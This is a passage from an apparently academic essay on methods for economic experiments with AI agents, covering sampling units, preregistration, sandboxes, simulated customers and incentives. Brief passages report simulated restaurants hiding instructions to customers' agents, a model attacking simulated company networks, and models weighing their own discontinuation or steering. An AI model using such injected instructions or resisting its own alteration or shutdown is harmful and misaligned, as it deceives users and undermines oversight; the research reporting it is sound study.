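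The scheme is less useful when the agent is the subject. Alekseev and Strobel define AI experiments as studies of how AI affects human behaviour, and they exclude studies in which AI systems deal only with one another. A market where buying agents bargain with selling agents therefore fits none of their types. The test also requires a single answer, although an agent has several parts. Ju and Aral's agent, for example, generated images with a commercial OpenAI model but worked on a platform made for research. Alekseev and Strobel count one experiment as quasi-natural even though its researchers had retrained an existing language model on advice written by participants. This suggests that they look mainly at where the model came from, but in an agent study the scaffold can matter just as much.

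### Which population does an agent belong to?

Economists usually know what their population of interest is, such as dealers at card shows. For AI agents, there are at least two candidates. One is the bare model, which a researcher sends requests to through its programming interface, as other software does. The researcher writes the instructions and supplies the scaffold. The other is the deployed product. For example, a collector who uses a card-buying service gets the model together with the company's instructions and tools and a memory of the collector's past purchases.

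Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, call this choice the candidate boundary. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same test. If both ran in the same scaffold, we can learn something about the models from the difference, at least in that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold designed for it, we are comparing two complete systems, and the better score may have little to do with the model. For example, when a task involves more text than a model can take in, the scaffold determines what is dropped, so a model that would otherwise have succeeded can fail because the scaffold dropped a fact it needed.

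Even a test of the bare model may also test the provider's other software. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider's filter can reject a request before the model receives it. A researcher who looks only at the final answers would count the rejection as the model's failure.

The right population to study depends on who will use the result. A company choosing a model for a new product needs to compare models within one scaffold, while a card dealer who wants to predict how buying agents will behave needs to know about deployed products. The dealer's population consists of individual deployments, each with its own user and history. Two collectors may use the same service, but if one has always paid the asking price and the other has always haggled, their agents' memories could lead to different offers.

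### Artefactual field experiments on agents

To study deployed agents, an artefactual field experiment should give its laboratory-style task to the deployed system, with its scaffold, memory and instructions intact. For example, a researcher could have card collectors' own buying agents bid for tokens in an invented auction. The same auction would be a conventional laboratory experiment if the researcher instead called the bare model and told it to act as a card buyer. Comparing the two results would show how much the scaffold, memory and instructions matter. They might matter little in an artificial task, since instructions about card grades don't help an agent value a token. Similarly, professional bidders avoided the winner's curse only in auctions like those they knew from work.

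This definition is harder to apply when part of the system changes. If the subject is the model, Zhu and colleagues treat giving it a new prompt as a test of robustness, because the prompt lies outside the model. If the subject is the complete system, a new prompt creates a different subject. The researcher should therefore give the agent the rules of the invented auction in the same way a user would send a request, and leave the company's instructions unchanged. A company may also want to test new instructions, such as a rule that its sales agent must check facts. The new rule is then the treatment, and the experiment is still artefactual if the control group is the system as deployed.

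The subject is harder to identify when a model changes but keeps its name. Lin notes that providers update models without announcing it, and cites a comparison that found GPT-4's performance changed substantially between March and June 2023. The June version is a new subject in a study of bare models, but in a study of the product it is the same subject at a later time. Applying an estimate from March to the product in June requires the same kind of argument as applying results from Atlanta to Phoenix. If an update arrives during the experiment, the treated and untreated agents should be running at the same time, because otherwise the researcher may mistake the effect of the update for an effect of the treatment.

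### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand subjects

Running one model a thousand times gives a thousand observations, but they all come from the same model. Lin separates three things that are easy to confuse:

- The unit of observation is a single response.
- The experimental unit is the smallest thing that the researcher samples or assigns independently. It may be a model, a prompt or a session, depending on the design.
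- The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion.

If one person reads 40 sentences, we have 40 observations of one reader. Counting them as 40 readers is an error called pseudoreplication, and so is counting 40 runs of one model as 40 models.

Starting every run afresh doesn't solve the problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) grants that fresh runs with the same prompt may be independent draws from one model's possible outputs. But the runs share their training and their parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so they are not independent in the way that different people are. More runs give a more precise picture of that model, but no information about how other models differ from it. In the snow shovel experiment, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times in about half of the combinations of political view and price, so in those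 cases the last 99 answers added very little to the first.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluation:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of runs per model, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between models rather than between runs of the same model. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

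Suppose a researcher runs each of 10 models 100 times. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5, and the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 20 independent observations. If ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 92. With only one model, the researcher can't estimate ρ, because there are no differences between models to measure.

Prompts cause the same problem as models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them as a single unit. For one of its measurements, counting each response separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

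A company that wants to know how a new instruction affects its own agent can randomly assign a thousand runs to the old or the new instruction and get a precise estimate for that agent on the tasks tested. It would be a mistake to use the same margin of error for a claim about AI agents in general.

A claim about agents in general needs many models, and most studies have few. According to *GYROval*, with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time gives one 8 to 12 percent of the time. Lin advises researchers with fewer than five models to describe those models and not generalise beyond them. Horton and colleagues have a stronger basis for generalising, because they used 43 models in their hiring simulation and calculated margins of error by model. Even 43 may overstate the variety, since models from one developer probably share much of their training.

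Horton and colleagues answer the complaint that one model gives only one observation by pointing out that prompts can make a model play many different people. This produces more varied answers, but the same model generates all of them, so any quirk it has can affect every persona. The reply works better for a researcher exploring ideas about people than for one measuring how agents behave.

### The researcher does the selecting

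An AI agent takes part in a study whenever someone runs it, so ΔP, the participation wedge in List's model, is zero for the agent. A difference in results between a conventional laboratory experiment and an artefactual field experiment can therefore reflect only the change in population, which is rare in studies of people.

Consent can still matter indirectly. If a researcher needs collectors' permission to use their buying agents, the sample depends on which collectors agree. A model may also refuse a task partway through, which is closer to dropping out of a study than to declining to join one. If the researcher discards refusals, or retries until the model complies, the remaining runs no longer represent what the agent does.

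The bigger change is that the researcher now chooses the subjects and can see how they behave before choosing. A researcher can test a hundred combinations of model and prompt in an afternoon and report on the ten that behaved most interestingly, perhaps without noticing that this is selection. List could not have done the same with the dealers in his gift exchange game.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists choices researchers make in these experiments, including the model and its version, the wording of the prompt, the agent's memory and tools, how long the agent may work, and what happens after a refusal. Each choice can be defensible on its own, and readers usually see only the final combination.

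To show how much an experiment's setup can affect its results, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the initial number and the truth, three ways of presenting it, five questions, and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On a scale where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ran from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the initial number, to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions showing that models anchor like people, or that they don't anchor at all.

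The full range probably overstates the freedom of a typical researcher, who would average over several questions instead of reporting one. The models were also answering questions, not acting as agents over many steps. But an agent study adds choices about tools, memory and time, so the problem is unlikely to be smaller there.

Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. The proposed template asks them to record:

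- the exact model version, settings and limits on the agent's work
- the full text of every prompt
- how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses
- the main outcome, the statistical test, and the rules for refusals and failed runs
- every model and prompt in any robustness check, with a commitment to report all the results

Researchers also have to confirm that data collection has not begun. They can still explore, provided they label the results as exploratory.

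In an earlier version of their paper, Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration would help when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that such cheap, quick experiments make it easy to search for a good result. In the 2026 version, Horton and colleagues recognise this danger, which they call prompt hacking, and recommend showing results for many variations of the prompt and publishing all the code. Vaccaro agrees with publishing code, but notes that it reveals only the version a researcher kept, and that few reviewers will spend the time and money to test others.

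Both sides have a point, and the better remedy depends on the study. If a simulation runs on a model that anyone can download, open code resolves much of the doubt, because a sceptic can change the prompt and see what happens. But nobody can rerun last month's dealings between a deployed agent and its customers, and the provider may since have replaced the model. A record made in advance is much more valuable for studies like these. It still depends on the researcher's honesty, since a researcher could explore first, register the version that worked, and leave out the pilot tests.

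Preregistration doesn't make the chosen models representative. Vaccaro accepts that any single registered version is arbitrary, and suggests registering a set of models and prompts with a rule for combining the results. This prevents researchers from picking favourites afterwards, but they still have to explain which population of agents the set represents.

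## Sandboxes, real tools and simulated counterparties

List's model represents the environment with a single binary variable, E, but the environments in studies of AI agents often combine natural and constructed parts. For example, an agent may use a working email program to write to a customer played by another language model, about a baseball card that doesn't exist.

### The parts of an environment

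It helps to divide the environment into six parts, each of which can be real or artificial. For an agent that buys cards, they are:

- **Tools:** the browser, email account and payment card it works with.
- **Goods:** the cards.
- **Information:** what the agent can look up, such as past prices.
- **Counterparties:** the sellers.
- **Rules:** how offers, payments and refunds work, and what counts as success.
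- **Time:** whether a seller replies in seconds or days, and whether prices change in the meantime.

Goods and rules correspond to two of Harrison and List's six factors. Tools, counterparties and time are parts of a third, the environment in which the subjects operate. Stakes are not listed with these five because they depend on who gains or loses from what the agent does.

Three set-ups are common in agent studies, and they make different parts real.

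| Part | Abstract game in text | Sandbox with working software | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Commands invented for the game | Real programs | Invented commands for searching, messaging and paying |
| Goods | Tokens or unnamed products | Often real files or code | Invented products |
| Information | Whatever the game reveals | A fixed set of documents or data | Invented profiles and catalogues |
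| Counterparties | None, or a formula | Usually none | Other models |
| Rules | The researcher's | Mostly those of the software | The researcher's |
| Time | Numbered turns | As fast as the software runs | As fast as the models reply |

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) uses the first set-up. In one of its tasks, an agent sets prices for 100 periods and must learn from its sales how demand responds to price. A formula that the agent can't see determines how much customers buy. Fish and colleagues kept the environment simple so they could calculate the most profitable price in every period and measure how far the agent falls short. They contrast it with Vending-Bench, a more lifelike simulation of a vending machine business in which nobody can calculate the best possible result.

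The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks to find out whether a model can break into them. According to AISI, these networks lack the active defenders and defensive software of a well-protected company, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off a security alert. When Anthropic's model Mythos Preview succeeded on one of these networks, AISI concluded that it could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems. A sandbox can therefore contain realistic software but leave out the people who would work against the agent.

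The simulated market has the opposite strengths. Its tools and goods are invented, but the agent has to deal with counterparties that reply, refuse and compete. Neither set-up is closer to ordinary life in every respect, so they have no fixed order on the spectrum.

### Do real tools make a study framed?

In Harrison and List's scheme, a framed field experiment is an artefactual one with "field context in the commodity, task, stakes, or information set". It therefore needs both subjects from the population of interest and field context. If that population is deployed products, a study of a bare model with a real browser doesn't qualify. Like the restaurant experiment with students, it combines a convenient subject with a partly natural environment.

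Field context in any one of the four is enough to meet the second requirement, because the requirement joins them with "or". Tools are not among the four, so real tools count only if they make one of the four real. They do this in some kinds of work. For example, a company's own coding agent might repair a fault in a copy of the company's program, using its normal tools. The task and the information are those of its ordinary work, and no counterparty is involved. This is a framed field experiment, leaving aside whether the agent can tell that it is in a study.

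Selling is different because the task is to persuade a customer. Suppose a sales agent uses a real email program, but a model playing a customer answers every message. The agent has no customer to persuade, just as a card dealer would have none if a researcher supplied a working telephone and had an actor take every call. In List's model, E is 1 only if the actions, goods and stakes are the ones people ordinarily face, and a sale to an actor doesn't meet that standard. On a looser reading, the study might still count as framed because the agent knows the company's real products.

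Real tools are enough to make a study a framed field experiment only when the whole task takes place within those tools. Otherwise, it matters whether the measured outcome depends on the artificial parts. For example, a simulated customer has little chance to affect the number of false statements in an agent's first email, but it determines how many sales the agent makes.

### A market made of models

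Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known simulated market. It had up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, with the businesses being either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Customer agents could search, send messages and pay, while business agents answered questions and proposed orders. The researchers generated all the customers, menus and prices.

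They measured how well each customer did with the formula

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is set at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants empanadas that cost $10 on average, from a restaurant with free parking. Buying them for $9 brings $20 − $9 = $11 if the restaurant has free parking and $0 − $9 = −$9 if it doesn't.

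When the software gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the maximum total utility. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though commercial models still beat a simple rule of picking the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred lowered total utility by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a quick reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer.

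Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from longer lists comes partly from their own design. An agent that contacts many unsuitable restaurants fills its memory with useless conversations and is more likely to receive a bad proposal first. The scoring probably adds to the effect, because a meal without parking is worth nothing in this market, while many real customers would park down the street. The bias towards early proposals is harder to dismiss because it is part of the agents' own behaviour. But how much a particular restaurant gains from it depends on who replies first, and in a simulation the order of replies has nothing to do with how restaurants run their businesses.

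The restaurants in Magentic Marketplace are artificial because the agents representing them worked for nobody, not because those agents were models. A company's deployed sales agent is a real counterparty, since it has its own instructions and somebody profits when it makes a sale. Companies already use AI agents to answer customers, and a card-buying agent may soon deal mostly with other agents.

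### When the artificial parts produce the result

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, traced a promising result from a simulated market to the way they had built the market. They tested whether two rules, or guardrails, would improve hotel bookings between AI agents. One rule stopped the seller's agent from learning the buyer's budget, urgency or alternatives. The other limited the basic package to essentials, so that buyers could decline extras such as breakfast or a view.

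The outcome was welfare, defined as the room's value to the buyer minus both its cost to the seller and the value of the buyer's best alternative. The price doesn't affect welfare because the buyer's payment goes to the seller. If a buyer with no useful alternative values a room at $150 and it costs the seller $90, a booking creates $60 of welfare whether the price is $140 or $120. The lower price gives the buyer $20 more and the seller $20 less.

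The same model played both buyer and seller. Zhu and Chang tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, an older model family, each with 30 invented buyer profiles. At first, the two rules together seemed to work at every size. But the groups with and without the rules had used different offer forms. With the rules, the form listed extras separately and the buyer could choose among them, while without the rules the buyer had to accept or reject a single package. Zhu and Chang then reran the experiment with the same form and the same way of choosing for both groups.

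| Model size | Effect on welfare, different forms | Effect on welfare, same form | 95 percent interval, same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

Most of the apparent benefit at the smallest size came from the form, and at the middle size the effect changed sign. The gain at the largest size was also unreliable. Zhu and Chang reran each case three times for the four buyers who had gained most at that size. Their average gain fell from 229 units to 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Some fall was likely, because Zhu and Chang had picked those buyers for their extreme results. But about half of the variation in this repeat test came from differences between identical runs.

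Another test examined whether the simulated sellers were pursuing profit. A seller strongly instructed to increase profit asked roughly five times as many questions to find out what the buyer would pay, but earned 33.8 units, compared with 57.5 for a seller described only as self-interested. The test used only three buyers with two runs each, so it doesn't show that stronger instructions reduce profit. The result also leaves it unclear whether the model behaved like the strategic seller that the rules are meant to restrain.

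The most revealing step was to replace the model with two scripted sellers.

| Scripted seller | Change for buyers | Change for sellers | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the most profitable offer | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Forces buyers to take extras worth less than they cost | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

With the same rules, buyers and measurements, the guardrails' effect on welfare is negative for one seller and positive for the other. Whether they would help in a real market therefore depends on which kind of seller is there, which the simulation can't establish.

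Zhu and Chang propose four checks before anyone draws policy conclusions from such a simulation. The agents should respond to the incentives the researcher describes. The treatment should be the only difference between the groups. The effect should be larger than the differences between repeated runs. The researcher should also report completed sales, gains to buyers, gains to sellers and total welfare together. Zhu and Chang judge their own first result invalid and the corrected one inconclusive.

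Newer models might pass the first check more easily. Before interpreting how a model trades off two goals, Fish and colleagues test how well it pursues a single clear goal, and they found that recent models are generally better at this. But a better model wouldn't have fixed the mismatched forms, and the scripted sellers didn't use a language model.

Experiments on people have the same weakness. List cites Huber and colleagues, who randomly assigned thousands of participants to different research designs that all tested whether competition affects moral behaviour. The results differed between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error.

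### Simulated customers and real people

Customer service agents offer a more direct test, because researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep everything else the same. Two recent studies did this with τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which an agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent has a database, tools and a company policy. A model normally plays the customer, and a program checks whether the database is correct at the end.

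Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8 percent of the time. The models were easier customers, who tended to provide all the details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong. About 49 percent of GPT-4o's messages were polite and 1 percent were short, compared with 15 percent and 29 percent of people's.

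More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically for this kind of role were not reliably better either. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, apparently because the models had trouble following the role. When Zhou and colleagues told one model how people had behaved, it became more human in some respects, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

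The scoring rule was also artificial. People judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those the program had passed.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a less one-sided error. With GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. To compare simulated customers with people, they chose 18 shopping tasks spread evenly over six difficulty levels, which were defined by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. This selection set the simulated success rate across the tasks at 50 percent. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time.

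The two averages are close because large errors cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 39.0 percent of the time. Seshadri and colleagues based each difficulty level on only five runs, so the agent had probably failed some of the zero-success tasks by chance. That explains part of the gap on those tasks, but much less of the gap on the 60 percent tasks.

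The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The typical gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Results with real customers therefore depend on who the customers are, so a researcher who replaces a model with people has to decide which people to recruit.

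Both studies compare success rates, whereas a wedge concerns the effect of a treatment. A simulation can misstate success rates and still measure the effect correctly. Suppose a new instruction raises an agent's success rate from 68 to 78 percent with simulated customers and from 54 to 64 percent with people. The simulation overstates both rates by 14 points, but the effect is 10 points in both settings. Testing an agent on easy customers may therefore still be a fair test of an instruction, provided that the instruction matters equally for difficult ones.

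In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) tested whether simulations reproduce real effects, although they simulated shoppers and not agents serving them. They took 67 past A/B tests of marketing material, in which real customers had seen one of two versions. For each test, they asked a model to play 1,000 of the actual customers, based on their profiles, and decide whether each would click on each version. The simulation greatly exaggerated the effects, with an average error several times the median real effect.

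The simulation predicted the right direction in 70 percent of cases. Always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57 percent, and a repeat of the same real experiment would be expected to agree with the original only 69 percent of the time. The real results are so noisy that Hut and Masoero can't tell whether the simulation can predict direction at all.

The researchers reduced the exaggeration by simulating a period before each experiment, comparing the results with what customers had actually done, and using the difference to correct the later predictions. In the 16 cases where they tried this, the squared error fell by a factor of about 77. Much of the improvement probably came from shrinking predictions that had been far too large, which doesn't help anyone choose the better advertisement.

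### The case for sandboxes

Zhu and colleagues, who proposed the candidate boundary, respond to the complaint that sandboxes are unrealistic by arguing that how much realism matters depends on the study's purpose. To compare two models, a researcher must test them under the same conditions. Suppose one model searches the live web on Monday and another on Friday, and the page with the answer disappears on Wednesday. The researcher can't infer from the second model's failure that it is less capable. BrowseComp, a test of web research, has this problem because it relies on the live web. Its successor, BrowseComp-Plus, avoids it by using a fixed collection of documents.

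Zhu and colleagues compare a sandbox to a wind tunnel. Engineers test two wing shapes in the same airflow to learn which performs better in those conditions, but they don't treat the figures as a guarantee for every flight. A sandbox can also be fairly realistic and still repeatable. WebArena, for example, runs working websites on the researchers' own computers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that controlled and live tests provide complementary evidence.

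The argument works well for comparing models, but nobody has a theory of how simulated customers relate to real ones that is comparable to engineers' theories of how air in a tunnel relates to air around a plane. Testing agents under the same conditions also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If one agent is good with cooperative customers and another with impatient ones, a simulator whose customers are always cooperative will favour the first every time. A researcher can repeat the test perfectly and still rank the agents wrongly for a company whose customers are impatient.

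Repeatability in this sense means being able to run the same conditions again. The results may still differ, because a small difference in one reply can change everything an agent does afterwards. Even so, Zhu and Chang found their mistake by rerunning the same buyers with a different form and then with different sellers, which would have been impossible with hotels and guests in a live market. List similarly points out that a researcher in a laboratory can enforce the conditions for a causal conclusion instead of having to show that a market meets them.

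Sandboxes are also safer. Bansal and colleagues let simulated restaurants invent awards, spread false warnings about food poisoning at their rivals, and hide instructions to customers' agents in their own descriptions. Testing those tactics on a public platform could harm actual restaurants and diners, and asking a model to break into a company's real network could harm the company.

### Replacing simulated counterparties with real ones

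Because of these risks, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing how much harm a failure could do. Paying people to play the customer is a useful stage between using models as counterparties and using actual customers.

This first change removes the unusual politeness and patience of simulated customers, and the result no longer depends on which model plays them. It also avoids having the same model play both sides, as in the hotel study, where shared habits may make the two agents unusually agreeable. But the people in both τ-bench studies were following a script about somebody else's order, so they could give up without losing anything.

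Paying people to act as customers also reintroduces a problem that simulated counterparties avoid. People know they are in a study and can decline to take part. Their awareness and their choice to participate can therefore distort the result, even when neither affects the agent. For example, a patient volunteer who wants to be helpful may be nearly as easy to serve as a simulated customer.

Using real customers removes the script, and if they don't know about the study, it also removes these two distortions. But a real customer won't repeat a request so that two agents can each try it. Customers may also learn how an agent behaves and treat it differently, which a simulator that restarts each time cannot do. And because real customers vary more than simulated ones, the researcher will usually need more conversations to measure an effect equally well.

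This makes it expensive to test everything on people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers to compare many agents first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. If it does, the simulation is probably good enough for choosing between those agents, even if its success rates are too high.

Some outcomes can't be measured with real customers. Zhu and Chang could calculate welfare because they had decided what each room was worth to each buyer. With a real guest, a researcher sees only the price and whether the guest booked, so it is hard to tell a rule that creates value from one that helps guests by taking money from hotels. One solution is to recruit buyers and give them induced values, as economists do in laboratory markets. The buyers would then be real people with a known reason to bargain, but the hotel room would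 be artificial again.

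## What is at stake, and for whom

Induced values work on recruited buyers because the researcher pays them. An AI agent bargaining with those buyers keeps no money, so a researcher who tells it to "maximise your balance" needs some other reason to believe it wants a larger balance.

### How payment makes a subject's aims known

Vernon Smith, who won a Nobel Prize in 2002 for establishing laboratory experiments in economics, worked out why paying subjects gives researchers control over what those subjects want. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980), he describes buyers who are paid for acquiring abstract tokens. Suppose the first token pays $10, the second $8 and the third $5, and the market price is $6. A buyer earns $4 from one token, $6 from two and $5 from three, and so earns the most by buying two.

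A buyer chooses the quantity q that maximises U(R(q) − pq), where R(q) is the total payment the buyer receives for q tokens, p is the price of a token and U is the buyer's utility from money. As long as U rises with money, the best q is the same however much the buyer cares about money. The researcher therefore knows the demand for tokens without knowing anything else about the buyer's tastes.

Smith compares the tokens to shares. A subject with no right to exchange tokens for cash has no reason to buy them, just as an investor with no claim on Chrysler's earnings has no reason to buy its stock.

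The method depends on four conditions. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Incentives*, a handbook chapter, trace the last three to the economist Louis Wilde.

- **Nonsatiation:** if two options cost the subject nothing and differ only in the reward, the subject always takes the larger reward.
- **Salience:** the reward depends on what the subject does. A fixed fee for turning up is not salient. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, adds that subjects must know and understand the connection.
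- **Dominance:** the reward outweighs everything else the subject cares about in the task, such as effort or boredom.
- **Privacy:** subjects know only their own payoffs, which leaves less room for envy or sympathy.

Cox and Sadiraj describe a market in which every buyer has the same value and every seller the same cost, but one side has more units to trade. Theory predicts that the side with fewer units will get all the gains. Trading was still highly efficient when values and costs were private and a small commission compensated people for the effort of trading. It worked less well when values and costs were public, apparently because people objected to such a lopsided result.

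### The four conditions for an AI agent

If an agent prefers a larger balance, this nonsatiation comes from its training and written instructions, not from anything it might buy. Researchers can at least check how steady such preferences are. When Fish and colleagues reworded a test of patience in 36 ways, the models' trade-offs between earlier and later rewards changed little.

Salience holds for the agent's balance but not for any reward, because the scaffold can update the balance after every sale but the agent never gets to claim it. During training, the model's behaviour did have consequences for it, because its developer adjusted it towards responses that scored well. That scoring ended before the study began, and may have favoured something other than profit.

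Dominance is the hardest condition to meet. A student may find the task tedious, while an agent may have been trained to be helpful or honest in ways that conflict with making money. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), agents passed up some credits to do the kinds of task they tended to choose. In some runs, one of two models also started with too few credits to continue, so the main agent had to choose between its own discontinuation and the other model's. This design lets researchers measure how many credits an agent will give up, which is better than assuming that credits outweigh everything else.

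Privacy is easy by comparison, because a model's input contains only what the scaffold puts there. But an agent that bargains for a principal needs some information about what that person wants, so the researcher can hide only the other side's payoffs.

### Does an instruction induce a value or assign a role?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, supports the first answer. It argues that training makes a model respond to incentives, and that later consequences, such as liability or the seizure of assets, will also influence an agent if they affect its goals and it learns of them. On this view, the instruction "maximise your balance" gives an agent an incentive, as cash does for a student in an experiment. Economists never needed to know why the student wanted the cash. Smith even accepted that make-believe profits can serve as incentives, provided that subjects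 get more satisfaction from larger ones.

The second answer is that the agent is only playing the part of somebody who wants money. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model may have no utility function of its own and simply produce what its training rules favour. Smith also warned about role-playing by people. Asking subjects to act as if profits were real can be informative, but the results are more likely to depend on the experimenter, the subjects and the complexity of the task.

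One way to test the two answers is to change how the payoffs look without changing the choice. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, did this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which models had to minimise their penalties. If both players cooperated, each received a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. An agent that aims only to minimise its penalties should play the same way at every scale, because scaling doesn't change how the outcomes compare.

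The five models made 200,000 decisions in all, and every model's behaviour changed with the factor.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Each model also received a line describing it as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish. Gemini's cooperation rate at those scales was 46 percentage points lower when it was described as cooperative than when it was described as selfish, but 22 points higher at larger scales.

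Most of the change came at the low end, where penalties were fractions such as 0.06, so the models may have been reacting to decimals rather than to small stakes. The Chinese and Arabic prompts also told models to maximise a reward while listing penalties, although the English results varied with scale too. People also sometimes play differently for larger sums, but they have more money to gain or lose, whereas these models only had larger numbers.

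The results favour the role interpretation for these models in this game. Three of the five are their developers' smaller models, and the steadier answers in Fish and colleagues' patience test suggest that the problem isn't universal. An instruction has induced a value to the extent that the agent's choices depend on the payoffs rather than on how the researcher writes them. A researcher can check this before the main experiment by stating the same payoffs in different units.

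### Promising a model money

Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published studies. Four described a hypothetical payment, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. They recommend including the usual payment rules so that the results are comparable with those from human experiments, though they expect the rules to make little difference.

They tested this by having four models divide 100 points between two assets in 25 rounds. Returns varied between rounds, and only one asset would pay out. A score from 0 to 1 measured how consistent the choices were with maximising some utility function. Removing the payment rule and the request to maximise payoffs lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.004 and did not substantially change the others' scores. But the prompt still listed returns in dollars and gave an example of "your payoff", so the models could easily have inferred the aim. The score also measures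 only consistency, not what the model is trying to achieve, so a cautious investor and a reckless one can both score 1.

Larger stakes lowered the score of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802 when the returns were multiplied by 10, 100 and 1,000. The trade-off between the assets stayed the same, so the model probably had trouble with large numbers.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting zeros in a table. The models got 68.1 percent right when told there was no payment and 68.6 percent when offered $0.50 per correct answer. Belotti and colleagues conclude that a model has no effort to adjust because it always runs the same process.

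That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment set reasoning effort to high where models allowed it and capped the length of every response, which left the models little room to try harder. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that telling five older models a task was meaningless made their answers shorter and worse, so a prompt can reduce something like effort. Promising $1,000 made the models more likely to choose a task but did not reliably improve their work on it. Stated stakes may therefore matter more for an agent that chooses what to work on than for one given a fixed puzzle.

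Belotti and colleagues also suggest detecting models that pose as human participants by their lack of response to money. This would be unreliable because people don't always respond to money either. Cox and Sadiraj cite a review of 74 studies of people in which incentives improved average performance in 22, made no difference in 28 and reduced it in 9.

A model might care more about consequences for itself than about dollars. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) attached two such consequences to bets: the loss of GPU cores (the hardware that models run on) and steering (which directly alters a model's behaviour). Some models, including Opus 5 and Kimi, became more cautious when bets had consequences. Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro were more cautious about steering than about losing GPU cores, while GPT-5.6, Gemini and others treated the two alike. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models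 believed the stakes were real. Even so, if a promised bonus has no effect, that doesn't show that every model is indifferent to every stake.

### Stakes for everyone else

Real money can change an experiment even if it makes no difference to the agent, because three other parties may have something to gain or lose. Here is what changes when a card-buying agent starts to spend real money.

| Party | With play money | With real money |
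|---|---|---|
| Agent | Sees a balance | Sees the same balance |
| Principal | Loses nothing from a bad purchase | Pays for the card and has to live with it |
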